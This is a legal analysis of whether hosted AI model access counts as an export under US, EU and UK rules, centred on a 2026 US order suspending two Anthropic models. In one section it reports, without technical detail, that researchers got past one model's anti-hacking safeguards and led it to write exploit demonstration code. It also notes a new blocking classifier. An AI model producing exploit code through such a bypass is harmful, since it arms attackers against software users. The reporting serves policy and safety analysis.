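The developer in Toronto is a foreign customer who sends prompts and receives text, but never sees the weights or the code that runs them. Under the 2014 opinion, no software has gone to Canada, and under the 2016 rule, her access reveals none of the model's technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model. The wording of the rules and BIS's past explanations make it fairly clear that her access is neither an export nor a release. The government took a different view in its June 2026 order,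 but that dispute also involves powers outside these definitions.

The best counterargument is that the customer in Toronto could use the model's answers for distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer object code, with difficulty, and BIS still does not count giving it to a foreigner as a deemed export. The comparison works well for a foreign student who uses the model in Ohio. It is weaker for the Toronto customer, because sending object code to Canada would be an export whether or not anybody could decipher it. The case against treating her access as an export rests mainly on the fact that the provider sends her no code.

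Her API key raises a smaller doubt. Since December 2024, under section 734.19, a software key that lets people use a program has been subject to the same controls as the program itself, and her API key lets her use the model. The section probably does not cover her key, because it seems to be meant for keys to software that the recipient has or will get, and it ties permission for the key to permission for exporting the software. But its wording does not exclude hosted software, and Wiley's account of BIS's traditional position assumes that the user has received no licence key.

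The model's output is a separate question. If she asks for code that finds duplicate payments, the output is an ordinary program. If she gets unpublished instructions for making a controlled turbine blade, those instructions may themselves be controlled technology, and they have clearly gone to Canada.

The second person is a foreign employee in California whose account allows her to open the file of weights. Until she does, she has only potential access, which is not a release. Once she opens or copies the file, the case becomes uncertain. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, and the abandoned 2025 listing supports that view. But looking through billions of numbers does not obviously teach her how anything works. If the weights are more like object code, giving them to her in California is not a deemed export, even though she could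 then run the model without her employer. If she takes the file home to another country, the classification hardly matters, because an item has left the United States.

Even if her opening the file is a release, it may not require a licence. Now that the listing is gone, weights that fall within the rules would ordinarily be classified as EAR99. A company could therefore make deemed exports every day as its staff log in, without having to apply for a licence.

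The case is much clearer when a foreign engineer learns the developer's training methods. Suppose a colleague in California tells him which data the company used, in what order, and how it corrected a fault that had ruined earlier attempts. This information is necessary for developing the model, so telling him is a release, and therefore a deemed export to his country, even if he never has access to the weights. As a rough test, BIS suggests asking whether the company would readily share the information with competitors. If so, it might fall outside the rules as a non-proprietary description, but here the company would not share it. Whether the developer needs a licence is again less certain, because there is no longer a listed item for which the methods could be "required".

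The engineer cannot run the model with what he has heard, and he would need data, chips and a lot of money to use that knowledge. But the company can never take the knowledge back, whereas it can cut off the Toronto customer's access immediately. The deemed-export rule makes more sense given this difference, because it targets a lasting kind of transfer, though only the kind that happens when a person learns something.

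The last person is a foreign contractor in the United States who grades the model's answers and sees nothing else. She has no more access to the model than the customer does, and probably less, because she may not choose the questions. Seeing ten thousand answers teaches her how the model behaves without showing her the weights or the methods that produced them. If her employer also gives her confidential notes on how the grades will be used in training, those notes could count as technology.

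A model's answers may also involve a release. Developers test whether their models will give dangerous help, and someone has to read the results. If the contractor's job is to judge whether an answer about missile guidance is correct, a correct answer may reveal controlled technology to her. Her employer would find it hard to claim ignorance, since it wrote the question and gave her the answer to read. Nobody can say in advance whether her work involves a release, because that depends on what the model writes. To be safe, the employer would have to check the answers before she sees them, which would repeat much of the work it hired her to do.

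## The June 2026 order that treated model access as an export

Under those definitions, the developer in Toronto probably receives no export when she sends a prompt to a server in California. But on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department treated such access as an export. It told Anthropic not to give any foreigner access to two of its models without a licence, and no customer anywhere could use either model for the next two weeks.

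### From the launch to the last letter

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for people who defend computer networks.

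Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a scramble of about 24 hours in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a stated kind of transaction. BIS can issue one without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. Lutnick demanded a licence for any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person'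 wherever located", and he threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order covered the developer in Toronto, a French student in Ohio, and the foreign engineers on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that challenged the order in court. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

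Two weeks later Lutnick relaxed the order, but only for Mythos. He wrote in a 26 June letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Around 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable, the model the public had been using, remained unavailable.

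On 30 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic reopened Fable to the public the next day. Mythos remained partly restricted, as Anthropic was still discussing with the government which further Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could have it.

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

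The government and Anthropic agree that someone got past Fable's safeguards, but disagree about how much that mattered. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the bypass made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after the company refused. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon (S&P Global, 2026). He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department, makes such assessments.

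Anthropic says the bypass was narrow. It had led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. In its statement of 12 June, the company called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later ran the same exercise on other models. All of them could produce the demonstration code, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to Anthropic could not restrict.

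Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also reported that, by all accounts, the abilities in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic seems to have the stronger case about what this particular bypass gave an attacker.

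The government may have been more worried about future bypasses, since CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more serious ones were close. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using what Anthropic describes as a better hacker than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had said that no provider could make its safeguards perfect, and that someone would probably eventually find a bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

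This fear is reasonable, but it does not explain why the order targeted foreigners. An American criminal with an account could have used the same bypass. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have complied fully with the order and still left the flaw open to every citizen and green card holder in the United States.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests for help with ordinary code more often than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

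### The government's case in four premises

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, which Mayer Brown identify as section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the statute behind the export rules, and section 744.22(b) of the rules themselves. To get from these to an order covering every foreign user, Commerce has to argue something like this:

1. Each model is an item subject to the EAR.
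2. Letting a foreign person use a hosted model exports or releases that item.
3. The risk that foreign military intelligence will use the models, which section 744.22 addresses, justifies a licence requirement for everyone.
4. Section 4817 lets Commerce put interim controls on the models as an emerging technology.

Commerce needs both of the first two premises and at least one of the others. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, but he was working from Anthropic's description of the order. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and most of the detailed objections come from lawyers who had seen what the letter relied on.

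#### The model as an item

Commerce can defend the first premise most easily, because a model is a set of files that somebody could copy onto a drive and carry out of the country. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the rules, listed or not, so Commerce did not have to list the models before sending the letter. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit these rules best because they are the actual technology.

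But Lutnick named the models and not their weights. Mayer Brown's lawyers say that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. Nor did Lutnick say which item Fable or Mythos was "necessary" for, as the definition of technology requires. (The definition in the EAR does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996.)

Commerce could probably have met this objection by naming the weights or by calling the models software. But an order limited to the weights would have applied to foreign employees at Anthropic who could open the files, not to customers. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

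The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" in section 734.7, which exempts software that has been widely disseminated. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, but nobody outside Anthropic had received the program. To claim the exemption, Anthropic would have to argue that letting people use a hosted model disseminates it, which is uncomfortably close to what Commerce needs for its second premise.

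#### Use as a release

The second premise is the weakest because it conflicts with both BIS's opinions on cloud computing and its definition of a release. Lutnick's letter covered both sending a model out of the United States and releasing it to a foreign national. A customer who receives only answers does not obviously fit either description. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who criticised the order after reading the full letter, wrote, "There's no 'export' here to restrict" (Phillips-Robins (2026), in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*).

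The best case for Commerce rests on the purpose of export controls, which is to keep dangerous abilities away from adversaries. An adversary who can use Mythos for a month has much of what the controls are supposed to deny him. On this view, BIS wrote its old opinions with much weaker programs in mind and is free to treat a far more powerful service differently. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said of the order in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026) that there were "probably ways you could do it", though he had not seen the letter and found it unclear how the parts fitted together. Commerce could also argue that users might copy a model's abilities through distillation, or that some answers are themselves controlled technology.

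Although BIS can depart from its old opinions, the definition of a release is part of the regulations. BIS can amend it by making a new rule, but a letter to one company should not be able to change the definition for that company alone. The arguments about copying and dangerous answers also fit the order badly, because Lutnick restricted all use of the models, including the request for a program that finds duplicate payments.

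The essay in the Harvard Law Review also concludes that if use is not a release, Commerce had no authority to keep the models from foreigners inside the United States, since the deemed-export rule applies only to releases. McGuire added that the Biden administration had generally exempted new controls on emerging technology from that rule because it worried about the effect on American businesses.

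The first letter could even be read as not applying to hosted customers. Lutnick required a licence to export or transfer the models, and if remote use is neither, Anthropic needed no licence to keep serving customers in Toronto. Relying on that reading would have been reckless, given the possible criminal penalties. The letter of 26 June then made Commerce's position clear. The approved organisations were American and were regaining access to a model, so they and their foreign employees needed an exemption only if Commerce regarded that access as an export.

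#### Military intelligence as a reason to restrict everyone

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about this risk, but they call it unprecedented to use the section to restrict every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

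Commerce could reply that a narrower order would not have worked. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account as a Canadian without Anthropic being able to tell, so a licence requirement for users in China would have stopped only those who identified themselves truthfully. If the risk of diversion exists in every country, the control may need to cover every country too.

This is a decent argument for a broad order, but not for the one Lutnick issued. The same officer could just as easily pose as an American, and the order did not restrict Americans. The difficulty of checking strangers also doesn't explain why Anthropic's foreign employees needed licences, because the company knew who they were. Lutnick exempted those employees from the Mythos order after two weeks. Letters under the EAR also normally have much narrower targets. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related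 to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

Lutnick also did not say which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House members from each party asked him for the factual basis of that finding. They also asked whether freely available models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

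#### Interim controls on an emerging technology

Section 4817 avoids the mismatch over countries. It authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a model that can find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human expert is a strong candidate. There was also some reason to hurry, because a provider can sign up millions of users while an agency drafts a regulation and collects comments on it.

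The House members raised a procedural objection. They wrote that section 4817 requires interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging, and they asked whether the department had done this. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, since BIS does not put is-informed letters through the process it uses for licence applications. This may accurately describe how BIS sends letters. But the House members had asked about an earlier step, which decides whether section 4817 applies to a technology at all, and his answer does not settle that question.

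Even if Commerce had followed every step, the second premise would still be doubtful. Section 4817 helps Commerce choose which technologies to control, but as the Harvard Law Review essay observes, neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access to a controlled technology counts as exporting it. The order could stand if premise three or premise four were wrong, but not if premise two were.

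### The bill on remote access

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill had not become law by June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power, since the House would have had little reason to vote for granting a power BIS already had.

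That inference is reasonable but not very strong by itself. Legislators often pass bills to remove doubt. A member who believed that BIS probably had the power already could still have voted for the bill to spare the agency years of litigation. The vote also reflects one chamber's opinion in 2026 about a statute that Congress passed in 2018, and courts are usually wary of interpreting an old law through a later bill that never took effect.

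The bill carries more weight because BIS had for years read its powers as narrowly as the House apparently did, and had told companies so. The bill therefore looks more like an attempt to fill a gap that both the agency and the House could see than a clarification of authority BIS already claimed over hosted software. A judge would probably start with the definitions of "export" and "release" and use the bill, if at all, to confirm a conclusion she had already reached.

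### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the San Jose company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, challenged the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. The company asked the judge to set the order aside and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable.

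Legion's main claim was that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" (complaint, quoted by Rasser). As part of this claim, it argued that access to a hosted model is not an export. It also argued that no classification on the control list covers such access (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a letter under section 744.22 can cover items that BIS has not listed. It works only if access is not an item or an export, and in that case the missing classification adds little.

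Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had considered the doctrine in February, when it struck down tariffs that the administration had imposed under emergency powers. The doctrine could plausibly apply to the June order, which relied on a new reading of "export" to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people. The government could answer that it had restricted two models from one company for national-security reasons, which is much narrower than regulating an industry. It is hard to guess how a court would have weighed these arguments.

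The complaint's last main argument concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Lutnick had not cited. The act gives the president broad power over dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services under it, so it might seem a more natural basis for controlling a service than the export rules. Legion argued that the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials" from controls under the act, covered the models. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the act was an even weaker basis than the export rules Commerce used. Because the amendment limits only the emergency-powers act, this part of the complaint mainly served to close off that act as a fallback for the government.

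Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question. Commerce had lifted the order after 18 days, which removed the injury Legion was asking the judge to stop.

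### After the order

The administration had announced a much gentler approach ten days before the first letter. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers could choose to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and the president disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Kessler made the scheme sound less optional in July, when he told the House committee that companies that stayed outside it now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

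OpenAI had already complied with a government request without receiving an order like Anthropic's. On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, it released its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners it had identified to the government. It described the limited release as a short-term step towards wider availability.

Anthropic got its models back by agreeing to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing its current and future models, and report malicious activity. It also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and set aside computing power for their research. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for such a decision and gives the company no right to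 notice, a hearing or an appeal.

In practice, the government can get a hosted model taken off the market within hours, even if its legal authority is doubtful. A company that ignores an order it believes is unlawful risks criminal charges if a court disagrees, while one that obeys loses some revenue and can start negotiating immediately. Most companies would therefore obey, and courts would rarely rule on whether such orders are lawful.

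Whether remote access to a model counts as an export is still legally unsettled, although Commerce has now acted on the view that it does. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement without conceding that it had been invalid. BIS kept its opinions on cloud computing on its website after the order, and its November rule on remote computing left the question open.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control on models above some technical threshold, using a category of its control list reserved for such cases. Every developer would then know which models the government was worried about. But a customer who only sends prompts would still have a good argument that she had received no export, unless BIS also redefined "release" or Congress passed a law like the Remote Access Security Act.

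## How European law counts remote supply

The US Commerce Department had to interpret the word "release" broadly to call remote use an export. European Union export law can more easily treat remote use as an export, because a company can export software just by making it available electronically to someone outside the Union. National authorities disagree about whether this covers someone outside the Union who only uses a program on a server. The Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which governs the supply of AI inside the Union, is much clearer. It counts access through an API as one way of supplying a model, so a provider may have to answer to a European regulator even if it exports nothing.

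### Making software available abroad

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, requires a licence to export listed items that have both civilian and military uses. Sending software or technology out of the Union by email or other electronic means counts as an export, and so does "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the Union. The exporter is whoever decides to send the software or make it available.

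Suppose an engine maker in Munich owns a controlled design program. If it puts the file on a website for a partner in Brazil to download, it has made the program available even before the partner downloads it. If the partner can only log in and run the program on the Munich server, the wording supports two readings. The program is available in the everyday sense, because the partner can use it. But the Regulation refers to making the software itself available, and the partner never receives the software.

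Germany's export control authority, BAFA, takes the broader view that granting access to software can be an export even when the user cannot download it. In its guidance note *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)*, BAFA accepts that the user of hosted software neither has the program nor can obtain it. But it thinks that someone who can use a program at any time is in practically the same position as someone who possesses it. It makes an exception for software that only encrypts the connection between the user and the service. The note is not legally binding, and BAFA warns that courts may read the rules differently.

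BAFA's reasoning has the same weakness as the argument that a hosted user has the capability because he gets the results. The user can use the program "at any time" only until the provider closes his account. Elsewhere in the note, BAFA explains that a company makes technology available when it releases the technology and can no longer control or prevent later access. The provider of a hosted program keeps that control, so the two passages are hard to reconcile.

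DIGITALEUROPE's *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) argues for the opposite answer. The association represents technology companies, many of which sell hosted software. It wants the Union to declare that no export occurs if the user neither receives the software nor can reach its code. It argues that the key test is whether somebody has "transmitted" the software out of the Union. That isn't a strong argument by itself, since the definition also covers making software available. A better argument is that making software available means offering the file for someone to take. On that reading, the definition would still cover the download page in Munich, but not the partner who only logs in. This reading seems more natural, though a company in Munich would be unwise to rely on it.

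Not all EU countries follow Germany. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, reported in February 2025 that the Netherlands goes by the user's location rather than the server's, and that some states had no settled view. SIPRI identified four acts in a single hosted service that might each be an export: uploading the software to a server, giving the customer access, giving the server company's maintenance staff access, and the customer's download of the results. Authorities also disagree about who the exporter is.

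The Union's legislators foresaw some of this in 2021, when they called in the Regulation's preamble for general licences or a common interpretation for certain transmissions, such as those to a cloud. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) asked for guidelines that year, officials were drafting some when SIPRI wrote, and the association was still asking in October 2025. The Commission is now reviewing the whole Regulation and, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026), opened a public consultation in July that was due to close on 15 October. One aim, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, is to examine whether exporters in the single market compete on equal terms. A Munich company that needs a licence for a service its Dutch rival can sell without one could raise that in the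 consultation.

### The British approach

The British position on hosted software is much simpler. The UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021) gives the example of "Company H", which offers a controlled program for designing flight control systems as a service on its internal network. Using the program needs no licence, but downloading or viewing the resulting data from abroad may need one if the data contains controlled technology. This is close to BIS's 2014 opinion on app stores, though BIS only hinted that the output might need a licence.

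British officials look at where the intended recipient is and disregard where the server is. A company can store naval gun designs on a foreign server without a licence if only staff in the United Kingdom can open them. If one of those employees opens a design while travelling abroad, the company has transferred it to the country she is in, even if she shows it to nobody.

British export controls hardly depend on nationality, so Britain has no close equivalent of the American deemed export. A foreign engineer in London can normally see controlled technology without a licence, unless it is meant for weapons of mass destruction outside the country. She needs a licence to take it abroad on her laptop. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation is slightly closer to the American rule, because its controls on technical assistance can apply to help given to a non-EU resident visiting the Union. For listed items,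 however, those controls apply only if the help is linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

### Whether the export rules cover AI models

Neither the definitions in the Dual-Use Regulation nor the British guidance mentions AI models. The British list of forms that technology can take includes "models", but their place between diagrams and formulae suggests that the word does not refer to AI models. An AI model therefore falls under the general rules for software and technology, and remote access to it needs a licence only if the model is a controlled item and access counts as an export.

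The Union's control list has more than 1,800 entries, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission updates it mainly to match what governments have agreed in international bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 2024 the Commission proposed adding items on which those bodies were taking too long to decide. Member states can also control unlisted items on grounds of public security.

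Under Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation, an authority can demand a licence for an unlisted item by notifying the exporter, much as Commerce did with Anthropic, but only for certain uses. These include weapons of mass destruction and, in countries under an arms embargo, a "military end-use", which the Regulation limits to making or maintaining military equipment. A foreign intelligence service's use of a model to break into computers does not obviously fit. A separate power over surveillance technology covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance, so it does not cover a general-purpose model.

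BAFA already holds that remote use can be an export, which was the weakest premise in Commerce's case. If BAFA had tried to copy the June order, it would instead have struggled to explain why an unlisted model needed a licence at all, especially for customers in friendly countries.

### Supplying a model on the Union market

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, works like the Union's safety rules for toys or lifts. A company that wants to supply a product covered by the rules in the Union has to meet their requirements, wherever it is based. The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. These rules cover the models behind Claude and ChatGPT.

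Under Article 3, making a model available on the market means supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anybody pays. Placing it on the market means doing so for the first time. Since supply for *use* is enough, the customer does not have to receive a copy. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, removes most of the remaining doubt by listing software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to place a general-purpose model on the market. A recital cannot create a duty alone, but this one is consistent with the article's wording.

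The export rules and the AI Act both use the phrase "making available", but the export rules apply it to supply out of the Union and the AI Act to supply into it. Lawyers disagree about whether software is made available under the export rules if people outside the Union can't obtain the software itself. Under the AI Act, letting people in the Union use a model is enough. A court could therefore accept DIGITALEUROPE's reading of the export rules and still hold that serving any API customer in France brings a provider under the AI Act.

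The AI Act's wider approach makes sense because the Act is meant to protect people in the Union from what models do. A hospital in Lyon that acts on a wrong answer faces the same risk whether the model's weights are in France or California. If anything, a customer who uses a hosted model needs more from the provider than one who downloads it, because she cannot examine the model herself.

A provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it. It also needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider outside the Union has to appoint a representative inside it. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers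 of those models also have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

These rules took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that hosts its model could comply by refusing requests from the Union.

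### Free and open-source models

The AI Act places fewer duties on a developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. The licence has to let people use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer has to publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the explanations for other firms that the Act otherwise requires, and if it is outside the Union it needs no representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

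A developer that publishes a model's weights still loses the exemption if it charges for the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers also exclude licences with restrictions such as a limit on the number of users. Meta's Llama 4 would probably not qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta.

Below the systemic-risk threshold, the AI Act requires less paperwork for a model with published weights, which nobody can recall, than for a hosted model, which the provider can switch off. This makes sense if the paperwork is meant to inform people, because anyone can study published weights. The arrangement is less suited to preventing misuse, but the Act addresses misuse mainly through its rules on systemic risk, which apply to both kinds of model.

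### From California to Casablanca by way of Lyon

Suppose a company in California serves a model through an API. A firm in Lyon uses the model in a program that answers mechanics' questions about factory pumps, and sells a bottling plant in Casablanca a subscription to the program. When a mechanic at the plant types a question, it goes to the firm's server in Lyon and then to California, and the answer comes back the same way.

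Under the AI Act, the Californian company counts as supplying a model to a customer in the Union. It is the model's provider and answers to the Commission, although the weights have never left the United States. Even if the people who benefit are all in Morocco, the Lyon firm itself uses the model in France, and a company with a popular API will have many other customers in the Union anyway.

The Lyon firm supplies an AI *system*, the Act's term for a finished application rather than the model inside it. If the firm sells the system only in Casablanca, it has not placed it on the Union market and is probably not a provider under the Act. Once it sells the same system under its own name to a brewery in Lille, it is the system's provider and answers to the French authorities. If it also fine-tunes the model, it may take on some of a model provider's duties. The bottling plant has no duties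 under the Act unless the system's output is for use in the Union.

The answers are different under the export rules. The Californian company exports nothing from the Union when it answers a request from Lyon. American law governs that step. BIS traditionally would not have called it an export, but the June order would have stopped it.

In the example of Lyon and Casablanca, the firm in Lyon is the most likely exporter because it decides who gets an account. On BAFA's reading, the firm makes its own pump program available in Morocco, although the French authorities need not agree. The firm would need a licence only if the program were a controlled item, which is unlikely for software that explains how to replace a seal. EU sanctions can also restrict some services, whether or not anyone exports an item.

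The model is harder to classify because it has never been in France. BAFA's note covers a similar case, in which someone in Germany grants access to listed technology that came from one non-EU country and is stored on a server in another. BAFA does not regard this as an export, but says it may be brokering, which means arranging the supply of dual-use items between two countries outside the Union. By the same reasoning, the Lyon firm would at most be a broker for the Californian model. Under the Regulation, a broker of listed items needs permission only if the authorities have told it about a possible weapons or military use of the kinds in Article 4. If the broker already knows of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs permission. Member states can set stricter rules.

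None of this would affect the Lyon firm while the model stays off the Union's list. If the Union ever listed models above some level of hacking ability, the firm would need to know where each request ran. If the Californian company processed some requests in Dublin, the model would be inside the Union for those requests. On BAFA's reading, letting the mechanic in Casablanca use it could then be an export by whoever controlled his access. That might be the Lyon firm, which gave him the account, or the Californian company, which can shut off the API. If the provider's responses showed where the computation took place, as Anthropic's do, the firm could tell which requests had run in Dublin, but only after receiving the answers.

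## Model weights sent abroad, hosted abroad or published

Weights are the part of an AI model that fits export law best, because they are a file, and a file leaves the country at a particular moment, on a drive or over a network. If an American company had sent the Toronto developer's firm the whole model, it would be easy to say what the firm had received. It is much harder to say what the developer received along with her forty lines of code.

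The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted controls on model weights in January 2025 but never enforced them, and two Chinese ministries published draft controls in October 2026. Neither set of controls restricts weights that a developer has already put online for anyone to download. This seems odd, because someone who downloads a model passes all six tests of what a recipient can do with it, including running it without the provider and using it unobserved.

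### The American listing of January 2025

BIS wrote the American control in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of a rule on AI chips called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule added export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is ten times the threshold for presumed systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

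Engineers often estimate the number of training operations, *C*, with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token and is trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, just over the threshold. But many developers now divide a model into parts and use only a few of them for each token. If a model has two trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, training it on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

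A company would have needed a licence to export listed weights. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes exceptions for close allies of the United States. BIS left out weights that a developer had published, because it judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also left out closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one. A Chinese company could therefore have freed some American companies from the licence requirement each time it published a stronger model.

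The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS did not remove the rule from its regulations until November 2026, when it issued its rule on remote computing, though some commentators date the rescission from the May 2025 announcement. 4E091 therefore stayed on the control list for eighteen months after BIS said it would not enforce it, including in June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

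Now that the entry is gone, an American developer can usually send an unpublished model to a customer in Canada without a licence, unless BIS writes to the developer as it did to Anthropic. The customer would then have the model permanently. In June, by contrast, the government stopped Canadians from even asking Fable a question.

### China's draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies are banned from exporting or need a licence to export. In Announcement No. 48 (2026), dated 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December.

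According to Rong Zhihui's Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), the draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. The parameter threshold covers some models that fall below the operation threshold, such as the one above that uses 50 billion parameters at a time.

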